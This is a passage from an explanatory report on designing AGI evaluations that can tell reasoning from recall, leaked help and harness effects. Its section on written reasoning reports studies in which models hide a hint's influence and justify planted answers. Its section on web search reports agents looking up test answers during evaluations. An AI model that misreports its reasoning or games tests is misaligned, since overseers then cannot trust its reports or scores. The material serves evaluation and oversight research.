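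In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) built 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles in this way. They tested 11 models, of which the commercial ones dated from October 2024 to May 2025. The leading models solved nearly all the original puzzles but did much worse than people on the variants, and a common mistake was to give the solution to the original puzzle. Qwen 2.5 7B, the best of the five small open models, got 74 answers right, no more than half.

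*LastingBench* (2025) and *MatheMagic* (2025) made similar alterations to factual questions and arithmetic. In *LastingBench*, researchers rewrote questions so that they contradicted the original answer, and allowed models to reply that they didn't know. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, still gave the original answer to 40 percent of the altered questions from one set. *MatheMagic* changed the usual rules of arithmetic, and even the larger models fell back on the ordinary rules more often than chance would explain. One weaker model gave the ordinary answer most often when it also made the fewest formatting errors, so some of the apparent changes in its reasoning came from whether the researchers could read its answers.

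A wrong answer to an altered question doesn't always show recall, because the system may have taken the alteration for a misprint. People do this too when a familiar riddle seems to contain a mistake. Testers can avoid the problem by stating that the question is new and worded as intended.

Combining two kinds of edit also helps. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that models could sometimes solve school mathematics problems with none of their written reasoning, so they had either done the calculation silently or already known the answers. To find out which, the researchers made small edits that changed a problem's meaning, and paraphrases that preserved it. A model that relies on memory should keep its old answer after a change of meaning and may fail on a paraphrase, whereas a model that reasons should give a new answer to the changed problem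 and still solve the paraphrased one.

An Einstein test could also use altered facts. Suppose a tester gives a modern model the physics of 1911 but says that, in an invented world, Mercury's orbit lags behind Newton's prediction by 7 arcseconds a century and the Sun doesn't bend starlight. General relativity is wrong in that world, so a model that recites it fails. But Gunnar Nordström's 1913 theory fits both observations, and a model could remember that theory instead. The tester would therefore need to calculate the measurements from a law that nobody has published. Passing this version would no longer show that the system could have made Einstein's discovery, but a finished commercial model could attempt a similar task.

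### Fresh twins of public tests

For a test with many questions, the tester can write a new set of the same kind and difficulty and compare the scores. Researchers at Scale AI, a data company, did this in 2024 with GSM1k, about 1,200 new problems modelled on GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Some families of models did clearly worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both. GSM-Symbolic, published soon afterwards, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Scores changed even when only the names were different.

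A small gap is weaker evidence than it looks when scores are high. Suppose a model has memorized a share r of the public test and solves the rest as often as it solves the twin. If P is its public score and T its score on the twin, then

P = r + (1 − r)T, so r = (P − T)/(1 − T).

A model that scores 96 percent on the public test and 92 percent on the twin could have memorized half of the public test (0.04/0.08). The gap would be only four points because the model would have solved most of the memorized questions anyway. For a model that scores 60 and 56 percent, the same gap implies that it memorized only about 9 percent of the test (0.04/0.44). Small tests add noise, and with 200 questions in each set and a success rate around 90 percent, chance alone can produce a gap of about six points.

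The most useful recent results combine a twin with altered answers. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects and wrote 12 questions about each for the model to answer from the supplied text. They then made ten fictitious versions of every article, replacing people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. Hand-written rules kept each version coherent, so that casualty figures still added up and deaths came after births. The work took about 200 hours, and people had to correct nearly half of the questions and answers that an AI model had drafted.

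All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions. On reasoning questions whose answer had changed, accuracy dropped by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. On questions whose answer stayed the same, the drop was statistically significant for only three models. This pattern is expected if a remembered answer helps when it is still correct, but the comparison is loose because the two groups contain different questions.

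But when the models got a fictitious reasoning question wrong, they gave the real-world answer only 1.0 to 3.2 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model in the study, did so in 2 percent of its 325 failures. So familiarity helped these models without simply supplying the answer. Perhaps they keep track of familiar people and places more easily. People may have the same trouble with a page of invented names, and a human baseline would show how much of the drop is specific to the models.

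More thinking did not remove the effect. When Tighidet and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model from low to medium, its accuracy rose on both versions, but the gap between them grew from 3.1 to 4.4 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.7 percent on the real articles and 92.3 percent on the fictitious ones. These gaps are much smaller than the collapses on altered puzzles a year or two earlier, though the tasks differ and newer models have since come out. Blatant recital seems to be becoming rare in reading tasks like these. A tester in late 2026 can therefore expect memory to show up mostly as a small advantage on familiar material, which takes a large paired test to detect.

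### What the written reasoning shows

Most leading models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Writing at length also helps a model remember, so a chain of several thousand words may be an extended attempt to recall the answer rather than a derivation of it. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that reasoning produced correct answers that were otherwise practically out of reach, even on simple factual questions with no steps to work through. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that models had stored but couldn't give directly, and at most 20 percent of the facts they hadn't stored.

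The written reasoning may also leave out what produced the answer. Researchers measure this by planting a hint. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added to multiple-choice questions a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. They looked only at cases where the remark changed the model's answer, and used another model to judge whether the written reasoning mentioned the remark's influence. It did so 59 percent of the time for DeepSeek-R1, 68 percent for a Gemini reasoning model and 47 percent for a Qwen one, compared with 13 percent for the best model without reasoning training.

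The acknowledgment rate depends heavily on the hint. When a black square marked the suggested option, the same three models acknowledged the hint in 25, 35 and 17 percent of cases. When the user doubted the first answer and asked whether the model was sure, hardly any model gave this as the reason for changing its answer.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the exercise on 12 open models with six kinds of hint, which changed the answer in 10,276 cases. By the main judge's count, the models acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 percent of those cases, depending on the model. These rates are not fixed properties of the models, because they also depend on the hints and, to a large degree, on the judge. For Qwen3.5-27B, one judging method gave 68.3 percent and another 98.9. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 percent, compared with 39 percent in an earlier study that Young cites. He attributes the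 difference partly to his more explicit hints.

A remembered answer is like a hint stored in the weights instead of the prompt. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have recalled or derived an answer, and that a model which recalls an answer mentions this as often as Young's models mentioned hints. If the written reasoning doesn't mention an earlier source, the probability of recall falls from 50 percent to about 9 percent using the rate for the model that mentioned hints most often, but only to 38 percent using the rate for the model that mentioned them least. Models may well report memories less reliably than hints, since nothing in the prompt points to the memory. The lack of a mention is therefore only weak evidence that the model derived the answer, though a remark that the problem is a known one is good evidence of recall.

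Testers also need to see the full reasoning. Using a rough keyword search, Young found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b mentioned the hint in 93 percent of its reasoning traces but never in the final answer. Asking a model for its reasons afterwards is no substitute. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted thoughts into models' reasoning, such as a decision to avoid mentioning Lincoln, which reliably changed what the models wrote. When asked, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the influence of plausible thoughts 35.3 percent of the time and of extreme ones only 5.1 percent.

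Some researchers object that these studies set the wrong standard. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can reflect how a model reached its answer without naming the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to look harder at one option and find a sound argument for it. The argument would be genuine, even though the model looked for it because of the hint.

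This is a good reason to test how the reasoning affects the answer instead of looking at what it mentions. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes a test that stops the reasoning at different sentences, lets the model continue many times from each, and records how the final answers vary. If 90 of 100 continuations from the first line end in the same surprising formula, the pages that follow probably didn't produce it. If the formula becomes common only after a particular calculation, that calculation probably mattered, though the model could have remembered it.

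### Tracing an answer to its sources

For the few models with public training data, a tester can search that data for the source of an answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose training data contain trillions of tokens. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the tool starts at every word of the model's output, finds the longest run of words from there that also occurs in the training data, and then discards runs that lie inside longer ones. In a short biography of Celine Dion, it matched several runs, including "Her career took off when she won the 1988".

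A match of this kind shows that the words were in the training data, but common phrases appear in thousands of documents, and any biographer might have written that one. The absence of a match proves even less. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, a 2026 paper on tracing code, reports that renaming the variables in a program was enough to make the tool fail. For passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source. Each new name interrupts the match, and the short pieces that remain occur in many programs.

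The location of copied text in an answer can also mislead. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced a model's answers to moral dilemmas and found that 86 percent of the copied tokens were in its written thoughts, 12 percent in its explanation and about 1 percent in the decision. Even if the model borrowed its arguments, the low share in the decision doesn't show that it made its own judgement. A decision of a few words contains very little text to match, and the model could have learned the verdict from documents that phrase it differently.

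Tracing is still useful for checking the other methods. A tester could run altered questions, twins and interrupted reasoning on an open model, search its training data for the same problems, and measure how often each method correctly tells reasoning from recall. Those error rates would be better than intuition for judging results from a closed model, although they might not apply to a much more capable model.

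### Recall as a matter of degree

Even with perfect tracing, the tester would still have to decide how close a source must be before using it counts as recall. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Reasoning or Retrieval?* that the same model can use both reasoning and recall, by interfering with each. They took multiple-choice questions that a model could already answer and fine-tuned it to associate each question with a wrong answer. They also inserted a misleading remark into its written reasoning. Each intervention changed some answers, and the two together changed more when they pointed to the same wrong option. When they pointed to different wrong options, some answers matched the fine-tuning and others matched the remark.

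Both interventions affected mathematics and logic less than other subjects, and larger models less than smaller ones. Wang and colleagues also found that models often wrote a plausible justification for the planted answer, especially models that had learned to reason by imitating another model's output. Repeatedly training a model on an answer is much cruder than exposing it to the answer once in a library, so the experiment can't show how much a typical answer depends on memory, but it does show that one answer can depend on both reasoning and memory.

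People also build on what they have learned, so the useful question is how much the system added to the closest source it could have read. The table gives a rough scale, with cases from earlier sections.

| What the closest sources contain | What the system adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| the answer in the same words | nothing | a model that reproduces a canary string |
| the answer in other words | rewording or translation | a solution found in an old paper and restated |
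| the method, applied to another case | carrying out the method, perhaps with a small change | talkie's decoder, which changed a plus sign to a minus |
| all the parts, in separate places | choosing and connecting them | most of the AI co-scientist's hypothesis about bacterial viruses |
| some of the parts | the missing idea | general relativity from the physics of 1911 |

The rules of an AGI test should specify before the run which of these distances is required. For ordinary ability, applying a known method to a new case is often enough, since most skilled work consists of that. An Einstein test requires the system to produce the missing idea. If the rules require only that the system has not seen the answer, its supporters and critics can disagree about whether the same output passes.

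The statement should be specific enough for an outsider to check. It could have four parts:

- **The sources.** If nobody can search the training data, the tester should assume that the model has read everything published before its cutoff, including obscure papers.
- **The closest known work.** Specialists who don't know the answer search for it and describe how near it comes.
- **The required step.** The committee writes down what the system must contribute that none of those sources contains.
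- **The altered versions.** The system must also solve variants in which the remembered answer is wrong, and the tester fixes the pass mark for them in advance.

For general relativity with a cutoff at the end of 1911, the required step might be to find equations that relate the curvature of spacetime to matter, and to derive from them the 1.75 arcseconds by which starlight bends as it grazes the Sun. The equivalence principle and tensor calculus would count as sources. A system that connected them but derived only 0.87 arcseconds would have completed part of the step.

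For a test with hundreds of questions, the tester can report a separate score for each distance from the original questions. A model might get 95 percent on the originals, 94 when they are reworded, 88 when their values are changed and 30 when the solution requires combining methods from different fields. Such a model rarely does more than apply methods it knows.

Even a careful search can miss the closest source, as it did with the Erdős problems that turned out to have published solutions. The tester should publish the list of sources with the result. If someone later finds a closer one, readers can work out how much the system still added, and the committee can lower the distance it credits without rerunning the test.

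## Keeping help out while the test runs

The list of closest sources covers what a system could have read before the test, but it can also get help during the run. The table shows six ways this can happen.

| Help | How it shows in the record | Rule or log that would exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | queries and page addresses; an answer that changes just after a page visit | run offline or allow only listed sites, and save every page the system opens |
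| Tools | calls to other programs; files the system didn't write | list the permitted tools, start with an empty workspace and save it at the end |
| Human operators | messages, restarts and edits after the start | allow no contact, or only replies fixed in advance, and log each one |
| Leading questions | prompts with ideas that the permitted sources don't contain | let someone who doesn't know the answer write the prompts, and publish them |
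| Memory kept by the harness | text in memory before the first step; later entries that didn't come from the run | start with an empty memory and save a readable copy after every step |
| Repeated tries with feedback | abandoned runs; scores or corrections sent back to the system | fix the number of tries, report all of them and hold back the score until the end |

Someone then has to read the record, which can be very long. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has language models do the first reading. It started with models that flagged too much, such as every internet search, and had people check for false alarms. The models became more reliable when CAISI gave them each task's intended solution, since a correct answer reached by another route deserves a closer look. In an Einstein test, a different route could also be a sign of originality, so a person should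 review a flagged record before the system is failed.

### Answers found online

Tests often allow web search because people use it in real work. But the answers to public tests are on the web. According to NIST, the US standards institute, the data company Scale AI caught models looking up answers during evaluations.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They studied agents that search the web repeatedly before answering, mainly Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research, which keeps a full log. On 149 questions about medicine and related sciences from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard expert test, the agent scored 24.8 percent with search and 15.4 percent without. It scored 20.8 percent on the questions where its searches turned up no site likely to host test material.

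The researchers conclude that contamination can inflate scores by up to four points, the gap between 24.8 and 20.8. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that the questions in the two groups were equally hard, and because an address on a site that hosts datasets was enough to count as suspicious. The agent opened a page containing the answer for only three of the 149 questions. It got all three right, but missing them would have lowered its score by two points. Even if the detector missed a few pages, most of the nine-point gain from search probably came from ordinary research.

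Leaks are much more common in MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions that many websites have copied. The agent found pages with the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Its provisional answer was right 19 percent of the time when it reached such a page and 79 percent of the time one step later, although the researchers counted having no answer yet as wrong.

A system can come across leaked answers during a test without its score rising much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from another medical test, yet it scored 99 percent with search and 97 percent without. It could already answer nearly all the questions, so the leaked answers could raise its score only slightly.

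Limiting the agent to approved sites helps only if the questions didn't come from those sites. Valyu, an agent that seems to rely on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, encountered no leaked answers on that test, but its leakage rate was 78 percent on questions written from PubMed articles.

A tester can look for such leaks before the run. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes a web search for 513 questions from MMLU, a popular knowledge test. The results contained the correct answer for 25.3 percent of the questions, and both the answer and much of the question's wording for 13.8 percent. Testers shouldn't do this with secret questions, because the search sends the questions to an outside company. ARC Prize keeps web search off during its tests for the same reason.

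The log allows another check after the test. *Agent2World* (2025), which describes a system that writes simulations as code, compared everything the system's search agent had retrieved with the reference solutions. It found no shared run of ten tokens in any of 50 cases, though this method would miss a reworded solution.

CAISI now runs its coding tests offline. In its cybersecurity tests, it lets models install software and visit approved sites, because installing software was the most common use of the internet in its records. A historical Einstein test should be fully offline, with the committee's dataset as the only reference material.

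### One model, two scores

Memory is harder to judge than search, as the dispute over Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 shows. The benchmark consists of games without instructions, in which a player has to remember what it has learned from one move to the next. ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model writes notes and chooses which to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and condenses the earlier part of long conversations, a process called compaction.

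| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

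Astra's score of 62.7 percent doesn't mean that it solved 62.7 percent of the games. The scoring squares the ratio of human to machine actions, so a system that finished every level with 26 percent more actions than the human baseline would also get about 63 percent (1/1.26²).

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the adapter as outside help. It notes that Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. On this view, the 99.9 percent score belongs to the model and adapter together rather than to the model OpenAI sells. ARC Prize gives this reading some support, since it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness.

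The opposing view is that the Standard harness withholds a memory any person would have. OpenAI made this argument in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), about five weeks before Astra's release. At that time the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model scored 38.3 percent on the public games, up from 13.3 percent, and wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the same games.

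François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, responded with a useful rule, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings open to every customer if the tester reports them and the cost. He concedes that models from different companies may then run under unequal conditions.

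The adapter seems to meet Chollet's rule. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes it as proprietary and closed to rival developers, but The Next Web says it uses documented features any developer can call. Rivals can't use it with their own models, which is a problem for ranking models but not for deciding whether Astra had help. If the memory starts empty and holds only what Astra saw and worked out during the game, nobody has given Astra a hint. The 99.9 percent result then counts as unaided, as long as the claim names Astra with the adapter as the system under test.

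ARC Prize still can't read the reasoning the adapter keeps. This matters little in a secret game whose solution OpenAI presumably didn't have. But in an Einstein test, where one sentence could give away the answer, the tester should insist on a memory that people can read.

The Standard harness is better for comparing models. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent, from a different harness, with the 7.8 percent that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard harness. The Next Web admits that it made the same comparison and gives Astra's Standard score of 62.7 percent against 7.8 percent as the fair one, which is still a very large improvement.

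ARC Prize claims less than many of these reports did. It calls Astra's efficiency compared with people a "material milestone", but it measured this in the adapter. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, relied on the same comparison when he said in OpenAI's launch post that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". When ARC Prize launched the games, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this for Astra. Its other co-founder, Mike Knoop, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize will now publish results from both harnesses, clearly labelled.

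### Tools and repeated tries

ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find paths, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, because its human testers had no code interpreter or scratchpad. Code can improve a score based on the number of actions, because a program can try thousands of moves in its own copy of a game without making any in the real one. Astra wrote these programs itself, so they aren't hints, but it's no longer fair to compare its score with a human baseline measured without a computer.

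Repeated tries can help even a system that learns nothing. If a tester says "wrong" after each incorrect answer to a question with four options, a system that guesses without repeating an answer will succeed within three tries 75 percent of the time. Picking the best of several finished runs also inflates the score. If a model's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten runs will on average be about three points above its true level.

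Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use "benchmaxxing" to mean rerunning tests under slightly different conditions to look for a better score. They were responding to changes in OpenAI's published figures around Astra's launch. A draft sent to journalists gave 98.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3, while the published post gave 99.9. Both numbers appear in ARC Prize's table, at max and high effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the better setting. The change is too small to matter here, but readers can recognize the possible switch only because ARC Prize published all 12 results.

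ARC Prize runs each setting once, so it can't pick the luckiest of several runs at that setting, but it also can't show how much scores vary by chance. In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning, and one run of each isn't enough to tell whether that difference is real.

### What a hint is worth

An experiment from October 2026 gives a rare measure of how much a tester's wording can matter. In *How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations*, Zhou, Wadekar and Zaldarriaga (2026) asked AI agents to rediscover a formula for how strongly n waves interact on deep water. The formula wasn't public yet, so the agents couldn't look it up. They had a program that calculated the exact interaction strength for any allowed set of frequencies, and had to find a formula that gave the same results.

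The difficulty is that different expressions apply in different regions, much as |x − y| equals x − y on one side of x = y and y − x on the other. For five waves, let β² be the smaller squared frequency of two particular waves, and let ω₃, ω₄ and ω₅ be the frequencies of the other three. Apart from a common factor, the formula is

β⁴ − Σ(β² − ωⱼ²)₊² + Σ(β² − ωⱼ² − ωₖ²)₊² − (β² − ω₃² − ω₄² − ω₅²)₊²,

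where the sums run over single waves and pairs from those three, and (x)₊ means x if x is positive and zero otherwise. An agent that tests only frequencies where β² is smaller than the other squares will see β⁴ and nothing else.

Zhou and colleagues ran six agent configurations, including versions of Claude, Codex and DeepSeek, once with each of three prompts. One prompt gave a true hint, that the answer was a different polynomial in each region, and advised testing on both sides of the boundaries. Another gave a false hint, that a single ratio of polynomials covered every case, and advised staying away from the boundaries. The third gave no hint about the form of the answer but asked for tests with widely separated frequencies.

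| Prompt | Complete formula | Nearly complete | Correct in one region | Only rejected the hint | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True hint | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| False hint | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| No hint | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Four configurations each found the complete formula in only one of their three runs, and each time it was the run with the true hint. If the prompt made no difference, the chance of this would be (1/3)⁴, or about 1 percent. The hint therefore probably mattered, though nobody can separate its effect from that of the advice on where to test. The hint contained no part of the formula, but a tester who used only that prompt would have credited four agents with a discovery that none of them made without it.

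Guidance can also make a system look worse than it is. Given the false hint, some agents kept fitting ratios of polynomials after exact calculations had ruled them out.

A human operator can have the same influence without mentioning any mathematics. The formula originally came from a researcher's session with Claude. He first suggested the expression for the simplest region, then asked for a more general one. His third prompt was "For the failed case, try to guess the formula", and the agent found the answer from there. Most of the agents working without a hint had also found cases where their formula failed, but they went back to the simple region. A reviewer searching the record for leaked equations would see nothing wrong with the third prompt, although it directed the agent to the failed case.

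Help can also come from the design of the harness. Zhou and colleagues later set up two teams of three agents, in which a leader checked the other two agents' formulas in new regions. Both found the complete formula without a hint. But the researchers had designed this workflow after studying how single agents failed on the same problem, and the teams used more computing. The workflow later produced a new formula for a harder case, so it was useful beyond the original problem.

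Neutral guidance should state the task, the permitted sources and what a complete answer must cover, without suggesting what the answer looks like. Even the prompt with no hint asked for a single formula valid in every region, which implied that one existed. A more neutral prompt would ask for the most general result the system can support. Hla's prompts for GPT-1900, which named the contradiction a new theory had to resolve, were closer to the true hint.

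CAISI puts its rules in clearly labelled blocks, keeps advice out of them, and checks that the rules don't forbid too much. In one security test, it had told models not to look up "any additional information", which would also have barred them from reading the target program's source code, something human researchers often do.

If the system stops early or asks what to do next, the operator could give one reply fixed in advance, such as "Continue until you consider the answer complete," so that the reply doesn't give hints. The tester can also show the prompt to specialists who don't know the answer and ask them to guess the answer's form from the wording alone. If they guess correctly, the prompt contains a hint.

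### Conditions to report

Even careful evaluators can run the same test under different conditions without noticing. CAISI had been running a popular coding benchmark with internet access while others ran it without, and it discovered the difference only by reading the records the others had published. The table lists what a report should state, with Astra's two best-known runs as an example.

| Condition | What to state | Astra on ARC-AGI-3 |
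|---|---|---|
| System | exact model, version and reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra at max effort (62.7%) and high effort (99.9%) |
| Harness | its code and designer, and whether anyone adapted it to the test | Standard and Provider Adapter, both documented in ARC Prize's public code |
| Internet | off, listed sites or open | off |
| Tools | everything beyond the basic interface | no added tools, such as code execution |
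| Memory | what it holds at the start, what enters it and who can read it | Standard: notes Astra chose to keep; adapter: hidden reasoning and a compacted conversation |
| Guidance | all prompts and all human messages | no instructions for the games |
| Tries | number of runs, and how the tester chose which to quote | one run per effort level; the best of six quoted for each harness |
| Budget | time, tokens and money | $26,098 and $18,817, although ARC Prize's policy sets a limit of $10,000 per run |
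| Broken rules | how the tester finds violations and scores those runs | replays available for outsiders to check |
| Human baseline | the time and aids people had | 90-minute sessions of about nine games, without a scratchpad or code interpreter |

The entry on broken rules can change a result considerably. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, found this when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol.

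The last entry raises the question of which aids a human candidate would be allowed. The people who took ARC Prize's test could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier, so a harness that erases a model's reasoning is stricter with the model than with people. They couldn't write code, so PRO-LONG, which lets the model do so, is more lenient with the model. To support a claim of human parity, both sides need the same aids. If a company wants to claim that its system matches a person working at a computer, whoever runs the test should give the human participants a computer too and measure how much their results improve.

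Einstein had notebooks, a library and years to work on general relativity. He also had Marcel Grossmann, who directed him to the mathematics of curved spaces. Under most rules for an AI system taking the Einstein test, that would count as a hint from a human, so banning all such help makes the task harder than Einstein's. A second copy of the system could take Grossmann's place if it has read only the same permitted sources, but a modern physicist couldn't, because she already knows general relativity.

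## Setting the pass mark and choosing the judges

Even when people and systems get the same aids, the tester has to decide before the run which people the system must match. The tester also has to set the number of tasks, the pass mark, the number of tries and how wrong answers are treated, and choose the judges. Any of these choices can turn a fail into a pass, so a tester who makes them after seeing the results can choose the verdict.

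### Which people to match

A claim of ordinary human ability needs a baseline from ordinary people, and a claim about paid work needs one from people who do that work for a living. Matching the best person alive would be closer to superintelligence. The Einstein test has no usable human baseline because nobody can give it to the physicists of 1911.

The choice of statistic matters as much as the choice of people. *ARC-AGI-3* ranks everyone who finished a level by the number of actions they needed and compares the system with the "upper-median" player, who is third if four or five people finished. Suppose four people needed 20, 30, 45 and 60 actions, and a system needed 45. Under the benchmark's squared scoring, the system would score 100 percent against the third-best player, 74 percent against the average of the four and 20 percent against the best.

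Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models, a report on a human baseline should give the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. Testers have to justify any unusual statistic they use to summarize the human results, and if they have no human baseline, they have to explain why.

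### How many tasks

Marcus and Brundage would accept eight successes out of ten as strong evidence of generality. Suppose a system succeeds on each task with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of passing is

45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰,

where the three terms cover exactly eight, nine and ten successes. (There are 45 ways to choose the two tasks it fails.) For p = 0.7 this gives 0.233 + 0.121 + 0.028, or 38 percent. For p = 0.9 it gives 93 percent. So a system that fails three tasks in ten still passes more than a third of the time. With 100 tasks and a pass mark of 80, the weaker system would pass only about 2 percent of the time and the stronger one nearly always.

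The extra tasks help less if they resemble each other. Seven of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. Adamczewski and Bloom say that one new insight might settle all seven, although they would be surprised if it did.

A system with a perfect score may still fail some of the time. If it fails a fraction f of the time, its chance of completing 30 tasks without a failure is (1 − f)³⁰. This chance is 5 percent when f is about 0.095, so 30 straight successes show with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 10 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take 299 straight successes. A company that wants to let a system work unsupervised should care more about this limit on the failure rate than about the average score.

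The same reasoning applies to a run of failures. Of the five models that Adamczewski and Bloom tested on 68 conjectures, Astra solved two and the other four solved none. A model with a 4 percent success rate could easily solve none, so the totals don't show that Astra is any better. The repeated attempts are more convincing, because Astra solved those two conjectures in all ten of its attempts at them, while the other four models each tried both once and failed.

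### How many tries

A system with a 2 percent chance of success on each try will succeed at least once in 100 tries with probability

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87 percent.

If a company announces only that its system solved a problem, readers can't tell this system from one that solves it every time.

Adamczewski and Bloom allowed one try per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two conjectures in a run that cost roughly $20,000. Further attempts with larger budgets and varied settings brought the total to five conjectures and the cost to more than $220,000. Two of the three additional conjectures were solved in only one of three attempts. Both totals are useful, but only the first can be compared with other models' scores, and Adamczewski and Bloom report them separately.

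Their budget rule also took away a third of Astra's possible score. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so the harness charged it at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. In that run, Astra disproved a third conjecture, which Erdős had posed in 1931. Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it because the true cost, $405, was over their limit. The correction was fair because they had fixed the limit beforehand, although Astra had planned its work around a display that overstated its remaining budget.

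Pooling several systems' results has the same effect as allowing more tries. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of its ten research problems received at least one passing grade, but four systems had attempted them. A claim about one system should therefore use that system's own total.

The total should also count only one kind of success. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) discusses a project in which researchers ran an AI system on 700 Erdős problems labelled "open" and reported that it had addressed 13. Five of these solutions seemed to be new and the other eight were already in the literature, so 13 out of 700 isn't a success rate for proofs.

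### Counting false conjectures

Failed attempts also take up other people's time. If a system proposes 100 theories of gravity and one is right, somebody has to refute the other 99.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, argue that a model that makes discoveries will also produce falsehoods. They build on earlier work about "monofacts", facts that appear exactly once in the training data. A large share of monofacts suggests that the data cover only part of what is true, just as a birdwatcher who has seen most of her species only once can expect to find more. A model that reflects this uncertainty will sometimes produce statements that are not in its training data. Many of these statements will be false, but any discovery must also be one of them.

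Uzunoglu and colleagues call the plausible new statements the frontier. The training data make these more likely than a random guess without settling whether they are true. Let γ be the share of the model's guesses on the frontier that are true. Out of 100 such guesses, 100γ are discoveries and 100(1 − γ) are false, so the ratio of discoveries to false statements is

γ/(1 − γ).

If γ is one half, the model makes one discovery for every falsehood. At 0.9 it makes nine discoveries for every falsehood, and at 0.1 it makes nine falsehoods for every discovery. The claim that goes beyond arithmetic is that γ stays below 1, because a statement the data had already settled would no longer be a conjecture. A model can raise γ by making safe guesses close to what people already know, while bolder guesses usually lower it.

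To test the link with monofacts, the researchers fine-tuned two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, on two tasks. In the first, the model received a list of chemical elements, some desired properties and the geometry of a crystal with the atoms' identities removed, and had to name the exact formula. The training materials came from a November 2024 copy of a public database, and the test materials first appeared in a September 2025 copy. In the second task, the model had to find the single edit to a 200-base stretch of DNA that would change its activity in three cell types in a specified way.

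The researchers kept the number of training examples fixed and varied the share that were the only one of their kind from 0 to 100 percent. A higher share led both models to give more correct answers on both tasks. On the materials task, gpt-oss-20b gave the right formula in at least one of 16 tries for 21.3 percent of the materials at the lowest share and 27.8 percent at the highest.

The evidence that false answers also increase is mixed. On unseen materials from the same 2024 copy, correct and false new answers increased together, as the theory predicts. On the later materials, nearly every answer was new to the model at every setting, and correct answers increased while false ones decreased. The researchers attribute this to differences between the two sets of materials. Since the later set is more like real discovery, a tester should measure the ratio of correct to false new answers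 in each test instead of assuming it.

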